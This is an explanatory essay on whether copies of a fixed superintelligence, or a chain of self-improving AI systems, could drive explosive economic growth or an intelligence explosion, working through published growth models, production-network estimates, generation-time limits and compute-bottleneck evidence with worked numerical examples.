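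The number of copies could be large from the start. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of those chips had been doubling about every ten months, and at that pace it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years. But a superintelligence might need far more computing power than a brain. If it needed a hundred times as much, the early 2026 chips could run only 100,000 copies.

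### Hanson's economy of emulated people

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy whose workers are brain emulations no more intelligent than people. Firms can copy them for the price of the hardware. Competition among copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running another copy, and the workforce grows as fast as factories can make computers. Hanson thinks such an economy might double in size every month or so.

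Hanson argues partly from history. By his rough figures, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 65-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two jumps are weak evidence for a third, and the pattern does not show what would cause one. Hanson's mechanism is more persuasive, because factories have never before been able to increase the supply of workers.

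Hanson's earlier paper, from 2001, gives a lower figure. In its model, machines are expensive at first and do only the jobs where they have the biggest advantage over people, but they take over most jobs as computing gets cheaper. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at 40%. Output would then double about every two years. Doubling it every month would require both cheap workers and factories that could reproduce themselves within a month.

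### More machines, the same number of people

To see what copying changes, start with an economy that cannot do it. Economists often write its output as

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the amount of human labour, and A is the level of technology. If L and A stay the same, doubling K raises Y by only 23%, because each worker has twice as much equipment but little time to use the extra.

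Suppose a country's stock of machinery is worth 100 and produces 100 a year. The country invests half of its output, and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. At first the stock gains 50 and loses 10, so it grows by 40% a year. But each addition to the stock adds less output than the one before. When the stock has grown tenfold to 1,000, output has only doubled, to about 200. Half of that is 100, which only replaces the tenth of the stock that wears out, so growth stops.

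Growth can continue only if technology keeps making each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek put that improvement at about 2% a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution. A superintelligence that only gave managers better advice would raise A, but adding machines would still bring diminishing returns.

### Workers that firms can buy like machines

Now suppose that AI and robots can do every job. A firm that wants more labour buys it, so workers become part of K, and output is simply

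Y = A × K

Human labour still contributes, but soon too little to matter. A now measures how much a unit of the stock produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, because the economy's main product is more machines and robots.

Use the same figures as before. The economy invests a share s = 0.5 of its output, the stock yields its own value each year (A = 1), and a share d = 0.1 wears out. The stock then grows at the rate

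g = s × A − d = 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4

The growth rate is 40% a year. New machines start work as soon as they are finished, so growth compounds continuously and output doubles every ln 2 / 0.4 = 1.7 years. The human economy with these figures doubled its output once and stopped, while this one doubles ten times in about 17 years, growing to about a thousand times its original size.

Growth in this economy is fast, but it does not accelerate. The thousandth robot adds as much output as the first, so the growth rate stays at 40% a year as long as the assumptions hold. That rate is sensitive to the assumptions. If the economy invested a fifth of its output instead of half, it would grow 10% a year and take seven years to double.

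People would not automatically share in the gain. If machines are perfect substitutes for human workers, Trammell and Korinek find that wages stagnate or keep rising at their old slow rate, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Output could therefore rise a thousandfold with little change in hourly wages.

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be for a similar model to produce "explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. In an economy that invests a fifth of its output, each worker could cost at most about $15,000. They estimated the actual cost at about $15,000 too, using 2023 hardware prices and the same estimate of the brain's computing power, and leaving out robot bodies. If the brain's computing power is ten times that estimate, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But they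 also cited evidence that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold difference in a little over eight years.

Machines could take over human jobs even if their price never fell. Firms have more reason to automate as wages rise, and Trammell and Korinek credit Hanson, among others, with observing that this applies even to machines that can do every task. If such machines have a fixed cost and wages keep rising, wages will eventually exceed that cost. A superintelligence that was too expensive for ordinary jobs when first built could therefore end up doing them without having changed.

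### Workers that also do research

So far the level of technology, A, has stayed constant. Now let the copies raise it by designing better machines, materials and factories, while their own intelligence stays the same. Leaving out wear to keep the algebra short, the model has two equations:

dK/dt = s × A × K

dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^(1−β)

The first equation is the rule from the previous model. The second is a standard equation for research, which Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones, with the stock of machines in place of human researchers. In it, δ is the productivity of research, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. β represents the fishing-out effect, in which new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up.

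These equations feed each other. Better technology makes the stock grow faster, and a bigger stock does more research. To see where this leads, define x as the growth rate of technology divided by its level, so that

dA/dt = x × A²

Working out how x itself changes gives

dx/dt = x × A × (λs − (1+β)x)

The bracket is positive when x is below λs/(1+β) and negative when x is above it, so x always moves towards that value. Once x has settled there, the equation for dA/dt means that 1/A falls by the same amount, x, every year. A quantity that falls steadily in a straight line reaches zero at a definite time, T. When 1/A reaches zero, A is infinite:

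A = 1 / (x × (T − t))

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. It happens for any positive λ, however large the fishing-out effect, because the workforce keeps growing fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

If s = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 3, then x settles at 0.5/4 = 1/8. If A starts at 1 and x is already 1/8, the model blows up after eight years. The values of λ and β match research cited by Trammell and Korinek, which puts λ/β at about one third for the US economy.

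| Years from the start | Level of technology | Yearly growth of technology | Stock of machines and AI workers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 25% | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 4 | 50% | 256 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 8 | 100% | 4,096 | 32,768 |

Technology growth of 12.5% a year is far faster than anything in recent history. But if growth starts at 1% a year instead, the blow-up comes after about twelve and a half years, because the stock of technology soon becomes large enough to speed up research.

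Nobody should expect output to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes it would, and he treats the singularity as a sign that something outside the model must begin to determine growth before T. The equations ignore, among other things, the time each round of improvement takes. They could still describe growth well for several doublings, and the growth in the early rows of the table would be enough to transform an economy.

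The model also assumes that machines can do every task in production and research, that half of output always goes into expanding the stock, that nothing in fixed supply limits production, and that λ and β never change. It treats each discovery as immediately useful throughout the economy. The assumption that matters most for a pre-built superintelligence is that adding copies is enough to produce more discoveries. If the copies ran out of ideas that a mind like theirs could have, β would in effect rise without limit and A would stop growing. The economy would then grow as in the previous model, at a higher but constant rate.

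A milder version of this objection is that extra researchers might stop helping beyond some point, for instance because experiments have to be done one after another. If technology then improved by 2% a year however many copies worked on it, and output equaled A × K, growth would still accelerate, because the growth rate would rise by 2% a year. It would go from 50% to 100% in 35 years, but output would not become infinite in a finite time.

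### When machines do only part of the work

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that a blow-up does not require machines to do everything. In the formula for the human economy, machines have an exponent of 0.3. Call this exponent α. In the version that Trammell and Korinek present, if machines do all the research, growth accelerates towards a singularity when

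λ / (1 − α) > β

If λ/β is one third, α must be above two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu get almost the same threshold, 0.68, from a slightly different model. Machines would therefore have to become a little more than twice as important in production as they are in that formula.

A superintelligence without robots would fall well short of this. It could take over research while people still did most of the production. With the same value of λ/β and a constant population, automating research alone cannot sustain even exponential growth. If the population grows by 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek's formulas imply that automating research raises long-run productivity growth from about 0.33% a year to 0.5%. Progress would be faster at first, as more computing power went into research, and this burst might last long enough for the copies to design the robots that automate production.

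Some fields respond to research much more strongly than the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek report a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software, so a loop confined to computing could be explosive even while people remain necessary elsewhere. If the mind must stay the same, software gains count only if they reduce the computing power needed to run it. Progress may also depend on information from economic activity, such as what workers learn on the job. In that case, even a vast number of researchers would be held back because the economy would be growing much more slowly than their population.

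### If a tenth of the work still needs people

The formula with α makes the generous assumption that plentiful machinery can make up for almost any shortage of labour. Aghion and his colleagues also examined economies where it cannot. Their work builds on an effect named after the economist William Baumol. When some tasks become very cheap and others do not, the others take up a growing share of costs and end up determining how fast the whole economy grows.

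Suppose each item people produce today takes an hour of work, and six minutes of that hour must come from a person. Machines take over the other 54 minutes of work at almost no cost. A person who used to spend an hour on one item can now contribute to ten, so output rises tenfold. It can't rise further without more people or longer hours, however many copies of the superintelligence are running and however intelligent they are.

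Even the tenfold gain requires everyone to move into the remaining jobs. If only the people who already do those jobs have the skill or the licence for them, output cannot rise at all. But the cap is higher if plentiful machine work can partly make up for scarce human work. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the gain for a moderate degree of substitution, within the range they take from studies of labour and capital in the US economy. The table extends their formula to other cases.

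| Share of work that needs people | Greatest gain with no substitution | Greatest gain with moderate substitution |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| One tenth | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| One twentieth | 20-fold | 400-fold |

How long the gain takes matters as much as its size. A tenfold rise over ten years is growth of 26% a year, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth. Over thirty years it is 8% a year, about as fast as the fastest-growing countries have managed. Either way, growth then falls back to a rate that depends on human labour.

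The cap rises whenever machines take over more of the remaining work. If they halve the human share every ten years, from a tenth to a twentieth and so on, the cap with no substitution doubles every ten years, which allows growth of about 7% a year. This is why automation can approach completion in the model by Aghion and his colleagues while growth stays limited. A mind of fixed ability might remove these bottlenecks with better tools, though not by becoming more intelligent. A superintelligence would already have most intellectual skills, so the human share would probably consist of physical work that robots do badly, work that customers want from a person, and work that the law reserves for people. Erdil and Besiroglu mention courtrooms and hospitals, where legally required human supervision could create an artificial bottleneck.

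After weighing these and other objections, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warned against placing much confidence in that estimate because it extends growth models far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### Epoch AI's simulation of the whole economy

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a more elaborate model, *GATE* (2025), that anyone can run with their own assumptions. In it, investment in chips and better software lets AI do a growing share of all tasks and provides more digital workers for each task. The extra output then funds more investment. The model uses the investments that an ideal planner would make to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

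The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* reports that GATE's default settings have the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the model's planner immediately devotes a fifth of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. A later Epoch AI article, *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, puts the ideal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had pledged for their Stargate data centres. Real investors do not behave like this planner, so the figures are better read as results of the model's assumptions than as forecasts.

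Some of those assumptions are doubtful. By default, AI without a body can perfectly replace human labour at every task, though much of that work would need robots. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub called its assumptions about adjustment costs and the costs of different models controversial. Epoch AI still came to think that explosive growth was possible in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected.

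In GATE, bigger training runs let AI do more tasks, so the model does not exactly describe a pre-built superintelligence. If AI could do every task from the first day, that part of the model would have no effect, and growth would come from running more digital workers more cheaply. GATE also leaves out the research loop that produced the blow-up above, so its high growth rates do not depend on AI speeding up technology in general. One reason for leaving it out is that it would often make growth hyperbolic, which the model's method of choosing investments cannot easily handle.

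Other models give much lower numbers. The research organisation RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where autonomous AI can replace them completely. Over many simulations, growth in the second world averaged 3.8 percentage points a year higher. That adds up to about 45% more output after ten years, a large gain but far less than a doubling every year or two. RAND describes its results as an upper bound on the economic benefit, so it disagrees with Epoch AI about how fast an economy can grow once AI has replaced workers, rather than about whether AI can replace them.

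### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Production data offer a way to check this without choosing a formula for the whole economy. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it holds. Binder assumed that AI could do the cognitive work people do and control robots, but ruled out new technology and any self-improvement to superintelligence. This AI is therefore less able than a pre-built superintelligence and, like it, does not improve.

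The method calculates how quickly an economy can build a second copy of itself. After each industry's output has replaced the materials it used up and the equipment it wore out, the rest can go into new factories, power stations and robots. John von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that lets them all grow together as fast as possible. That mix has far more machinery and metal production than today's economy, and far fewer shops and restaurants.

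Binder found that physical output could double roughly every year. If the economy reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months, almost exactly the 1.7 years in the worked example. Robots are a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that ran around the clock and replaced one worker earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

A longer version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), accounts for higher mining costs and construction delays. The doubling time is then 1.2 years if factories run at emergency levels and nine months if they never stop. If people consume part of the output, these times rise to about 2.2 and 1.2 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lets producers adapt their methods to cheap robot labour, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if all output is reinvested. Hanson's monthly doubling is several times faster than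 that, so it would need technology beyond what these estimates assume.

Today's economy could not grow that fast at first, because it makes too few machine tools and almost no robots. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the next. Binder also measures physical output rather than the value people place on it, and an economy can double its steel and machinery every year without doubling the quality of its schools or conversations.

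In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought researchers Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reach similar conclusions. They argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as resources hold out. If the robots also improve robot technology at all, doubling their number more than doubles what they build, and growth accelerates. Setting aside regulation and conflict, the researchers put the chance that automated chip production alone could sustain accelerating AI progress at about 80%. They mainly consider chips as a way to make AI more capable, but the owners of a fixed mind could use more chips to run more copies of it.

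### Energy and materials

Trammell and Korinek consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, noting that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. That margin is large for an economy growing at 3% a year, but a five-thousandfold increase takes only about twelve doublings, or 21 years at 1.7 years per doubling. If energy use kept pace with output, growth in the worked example could not continue for much longer than a generation.

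Scarcity would slow growth before then, though perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek report that less than 5% of income goes to natural resources. If that share held at 5% and machines did all the work, every 1% of yearly technological progress would support 20% yearly growth in output, compared with about 1.5% today. But the share might rise. When production needs a resource that has no good substitute, that resource's share of income rises as other things become plentiful, and its supply eventually limits how much can be produced.

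Binder's figures suggest which resources these would be. Mining accounts for only about 1% of US output, so even much more expensive ore would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and burning coal in its place would badly damage the climate. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Among metals, poorer ore matters most for copper. In an economy ten times today's size, mining a tonne of copper would take more than three times as much equipment, but aluminium could replace it in most electrical uses.

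### Construction time and the supply of chips

In the worked example, investment turns into working machinery at once. Real factories take time to build, so the ones that open this year come from what a smaller economy could afford when work on them began. If the delay is D years, the growth rate becomes the solution of

g = s × A × e^(−gD) − d

With the same figures as before, a delay of one year cuts growth from 40% a year to 28%, and a delay of three years cuts it to about 19%. Output then doubles every 2.5 and 3.7 years, respectively. Delays slow this kind of growth considerably but don't stop it. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* estimates that most factories take one to two years to build, and that robot crews working around the clock would need three to six months.

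Chip factories may be a harder case. Davidson and colleagues write that new ones take years to build. A commenter on Binder's post argued that cutting-edge chips could be the real bottleneck, since extra money might not expand such a complex industry quickly. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the necessary equipment to hold back the rest, but accepted that the tables might not show a bottleneck inside a broader sector. A chip shortage would be a serious bottleneck for a mind that never improves, because the number of copies can grow only as fast as the supply of chips, unless better chips or more efficient software let each chip do more.

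## Telling a one-time gain from one that compounds

So far the owners of the pre-built superintelligence have kept it out of AI research. Suppose they now lift the ban and set it to work on better AI. They might get one burst of progress that fades, or progress that keeps feeding on itself, and much depends on what they do with its discoveries. They could arrange the work in three ways:

- Fixed workforce: the laboratory runs a set number of copies of one system and never replaces them, even with the better systems they design.
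- Chain of successors: people use a system that never changes to help build the next one, then give the research to the new system.
- Seed AI: the system redesigns itself, and the redesigned version does the next round of research.

### A hundredfold jump in research labour

The research equation from the growth models covers all three arrangements, with research labour L where the machines were:

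dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology. Cunningham and colleagues define it by the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so A doubles when the same ability needs half the computing power. By one simple measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. dA/dt is how much A rises in a year, and δ sets how productive research labour is, whether people or machines supply it.

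As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for the fishing-out effect. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. If β is 0, a constant staff can raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks as A grows.

Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 1, and A starts at 1 and is growing by 50% a year. The laboratory switches on enough copies of its superintelligence to multiply its research labour by 100. Progress speeds up by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, so A now gains 5 a year instead of 0.5, and its growth rate jumps to 500%. After one year A is 6, and the same gain of 5 is growth of 83%. After two years A is 11 and growth has dropped to 45%, lower than before the copies were switched on.

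Real laboratories have sustained growth by adding staff and chips. If research labour keeps rising fast enough to sustain 50% annual growth, the hundredfold jump eventually makes A ten times as high as it would otherwise have been, and growth settles back to 50%. From then on, the laboratory stays about five years ahead of its old path.

### When better AI does the next round

Now let the laboratory give the research to each improved system in turn. Ord represents this with L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research and A is how efficiently AI turns it into work. Human labour drops out, which is a simplification. Putting C × A in place of L gives

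dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). Suppose the laboratory adds no more chips. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises.

For example, let λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, which makes the exponent 1.4. If A starts at 1 and is again growing by 50% a year, the equation becomes dA/dt = 0.5 × A^1.4. Its solution is

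A = 1 / (1 − 0.2t)^2.5

The bracket reaches zero after five years, when A becomes infinite. The table compares this with a fixed workforce that has the same λ, β and starting growth.

| Years | A, fixed workforce | Growth rate | A, with feedback | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 42% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 36% | 3.6 | 83% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 31% | 9.9 | 125% |
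| 4 | 4.3 | 28% | 56 | 250% |

A one-time gain and a compounding one are hard to tell apart in the first year. Feedback also does not guarantee acceleration. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, a laboratory that had each new system do all its research would follow the fixed-workforce columns exactly, because better AI would make new ideas harder to find faster than it added labour to find them.

A large enough one-time gain can also beat a compounding one for a long time. With 100 times as much labour, the fixed workforce in the table stays ahead of the feedback column until about six weeks before the blow-up, when A is around 10,000. Over the few years that most people care about, a very large workforce that never improves could matter more than a modest one that does.

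The L in L = C × A measures work, not intelligence, so a mind of fixed ability could in principle take part in this loop by finding ways to run its own weights on ever less computing power. The gains from doing so are probably limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level routines that run a model already use a chip at half its potential, perfecting them can only double the output. Bigger gains would have to come from new systems.

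Papers on this subject use r for different things. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because growth accelerates when either is above 1, but in the example above the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 2. Burtsev uses r for the baseline pace of research, which has no such threshold, and R for the reproduction number.

### A loop that runs through a laboratory

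The equation does not require a system to change itself. Because A describes what the laboratory knows how to build, it can rise even if none of the laboratory's released models change. One model helps engineers find a more efficient way to train, the engineers use that method to train the next model, and that model helps find the next improvement. Each of these models could be a pre-built system.

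The owners of a pre-built superintelligence could therefore get either kind of gain from it. If they keep using it after it has designed a better system, they get the burst that fades. If they replace it with that system, they start a chain of successors, and whether the gains compound depends on λ and β. A seed AI would go through the same loop with fewer people involved and perhaps shorter rounds.

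The loop can also run through several laboratories. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three developers that each have a reproduction number below 1 learn a lot from one another and go from general AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. In another, the leading developer starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1, but the laboratories share little, and the same transition takes 6.1 years despite higher research effort. The inputs are illustrative, so the comparison matters more than the dates.

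Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, which differ in what AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and tools, which yield better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. Progress in all three increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

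| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new system | About 50% | Ten-trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit out factories and print chips | About 65% | A further millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | A further 100,000-fold on Earth |

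Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software and chip technology together could sustain acceleration at about 75%, and the chance for all three loops together at about 90%. These odds are judgements, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The figure for software alone rests on an estimate that each doubling of research input yields 1.2 doublings of output. That is above the threshold of 1 needed to sustain acceleration, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so even odds seem about right. The slower loops have better odds because research has historically yielded larger gains in hardware than in software, and because robots can build more robots. Software would probably still come first, since the work is entirely virtual and laboratories can automate their own jobs most easily.

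### How long each round takes

In the research equation, each improvement takes effect as soon as somebody finds it. In reality, it has to go into a new system first, and training one takes about three months. This defect shows up if the laboratory combines both advantages. If the feedback example starts with 100 times as much labour, A becomes infinite after about six and a half weeks, before a single new system could be trained.

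Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time and argues that models of AI progress have neglected it. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much it can matter. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports that each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced the same 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

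In August 2026 Ord published a theorem about processes that improve in separate rounds. Let T1, T2, T3 and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and ΔA1, ΔA2, ΔA3 and so on the gains in ability. Ability goes to infinity at a definite date if and only if

- T1 + T2 + T3 + … adds up to a finite number, and
- ΔA1 + ΔA2 + ΔA3 + … grows without limit.

Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can become infinite only after infinitely many rounds. Those rounds fit into a finite time only if their lengths have a finite sum. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their lengths shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit. Ability then stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it a millionfold.

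Solomonoff's speed explosion passes both tests, because its doubling times of 2 years, 1 year, 0.5 years and so on add up to 4 years. It would still pass if each round added one unit of ability instead of doubling it, as long as the rounds shortened in the same way.

Suppose that no round can take less than three months. The rounds then take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and every later round also takes 0.25 years. At year four, when ability in the original series becomes infinite, this series has completed five doublings, a 32-fold gain. From then on, ability grows 16-fold every year. By year ten it has doubled 29 times and is about 500 million times its starting level, but it never becomes infinite.

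Chalmers's very strict definition of a singularity requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity. A seed AI with a minimum generation time therefore fails it, as does a machine that never improves. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but if it redesigned nothing else, it would probably soon run out of improvements. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, by contrast, could take decades to design.

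The minimum also limits slower processes. In Burtsev's model, each cycle can multiply a gain by no more than the reproduction number. If that number is 1.3 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by at most 69% a year, however much the laboratory spends.

Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, and eventually it levels off at some ceiling. Even if the growth rate rose by ten percentage points a month forever, ability would never reach infinity, so an observer who saw growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could not conclude that a singularity was near. The theorem depends on growth over the whole future, so measurements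 over a limited period cannot show whether a singularity will occur.

A one-time gain can still be large and dangerous. If AI only ran the existing research process ten times as fast, each calendar year would bring a decade of progress, even though the shape of the progress curve would stay the same.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers addresses the same issue for minds with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design another that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on. Reaching a thousand times the original level would take 73 rounds. That is 73 years if a round takes a year, 18 years if it takes three months, and less than a year and a half if it takes a week. The growth would therefore be what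 most people call an explosion only if each round were short.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that gains would stay proportionate through dozens of rounds. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but far less capable of designing a computer. Both objections succeed, so the Turing example gives little reason to believe the thesis, though it may still be true.

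The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a different argument in 2014. If computing systems have doubled in capability every 18 months under constant human effort, then improving them must have become easier as they got better. If that continues once the systems do the work themselves, their intelligence grows without limit in finite time. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. The industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years, a trend known as Moore's law.

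Thorstad also gives five general reasons to doubt that accelerating growth would last. One is that the burden of proof falls on those who claim that machine intelligence will keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude. Fast growth so often turns out to be temporary that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. For example, in a famous model from 1960, the world's population reached infinity in 2026.

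Another is the fishing-out effect, in which good ideas run out. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that ideas run out because of the problem being studied, so the effect would also apply to AI researchers, even if they don't tire or forget as people do. He grants that machines can master a large body of knowledge more easily.

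That answer is right, but it doesn't settle whether growth accelerates, because the equation already includes the fishing-out effect as β, and a loop can overcome it if λ is larger. The Moore's law figures are evidence that it can. In those 43 years the industry increased its effort 18-fold, or about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of input, the same figure that makes Davidson and colleagues optimistic about the chip technology loop. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but much more slowly than the chips improved. The five-to-one figure covers money and equipment as well as thinking, so the return on thinking alone would be lower.

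A further objection is that intelligence rises more slowly than the quantities engineers can increase. Chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

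Whether a gain counts as linear, however, depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a program that gains the same number of rating points each year also multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by a constant factor, which is exponential progress. A scale can also make progress look greater than it is. A system's average time between mistakes may go to infinity only because it now gets every answer right on one kind of task. The objection is therefore a good reason to ask anyone who forecasts a thousandfold rise in intelligence what they are measuring, but it is weaker evidence that progress will slow.

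Thorstad's two remaining reasons are physical limits and bottlenecks. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes them harder to cool. But such limits could allow an enormous rise first, if the estimates of the room left in each loop are even roughly right. A single step that nobody can speed up would be a bottleneck, and it could stop the process much sooner.

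### Whether experiments hold the researchers back

The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power. A laboratory can come up with a million ideas for better training, but it has to test them, and large experiments use many chips. If every idea needs a full-scale test, the millionth copy of a superintelligence adds almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing power. They describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance through better-designed experiments. When σ is below 1, extra thinking stops helping beyond some point. With the laboratory's supply of chips held fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

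- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to the share of thinking in research. If that share is half, the λ of 0.8 in the worked example acts like 0.4, which only equals β, so growth is merely exponential.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

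To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so a laboratory that could easily substitute computing power for employees should have bought far more of it per employee. In their baseline model the laboratories did so, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. On that estimate, limited computing power would not stop an explosion.

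Their other model uses the number of experiments close to the size of a laboratory's largest AI models, instead of raw computing power. The largest AI models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as each calculation got cheaper. Laboratories spent more on experiments anyway, which suggests that the experiments were essential. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. Theory rules out a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

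The two models give opposite answers, and the data, only 27 observations, are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for the computing power each laboratory used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the baseline estimate dropped below the threshold, to 0.89.

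The data also come from human researchers, and a superintelligence might be much better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Both models treat that skill as fixed. If a superintelligence could learn as much as people do from tests a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many equally informative tests. That would be another one-time gain, unless each new system improved the skill further.

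A shortage of experiments would limit progress under all three arrangements. It would shrink the burst of progress from a fixed workforce, and it could stop a chain of successors or a seed AI from compounding until the chip loops supplied more computing power. Some better algorithms may help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep making discoveries that barely improve its models.

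### Estimating the strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute over σ by asking how strong the whole loop is now. They call growth self-sustaining if AI progress would keep accelerating with no further increase in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the effect of more able AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI ability.

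They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% per point.

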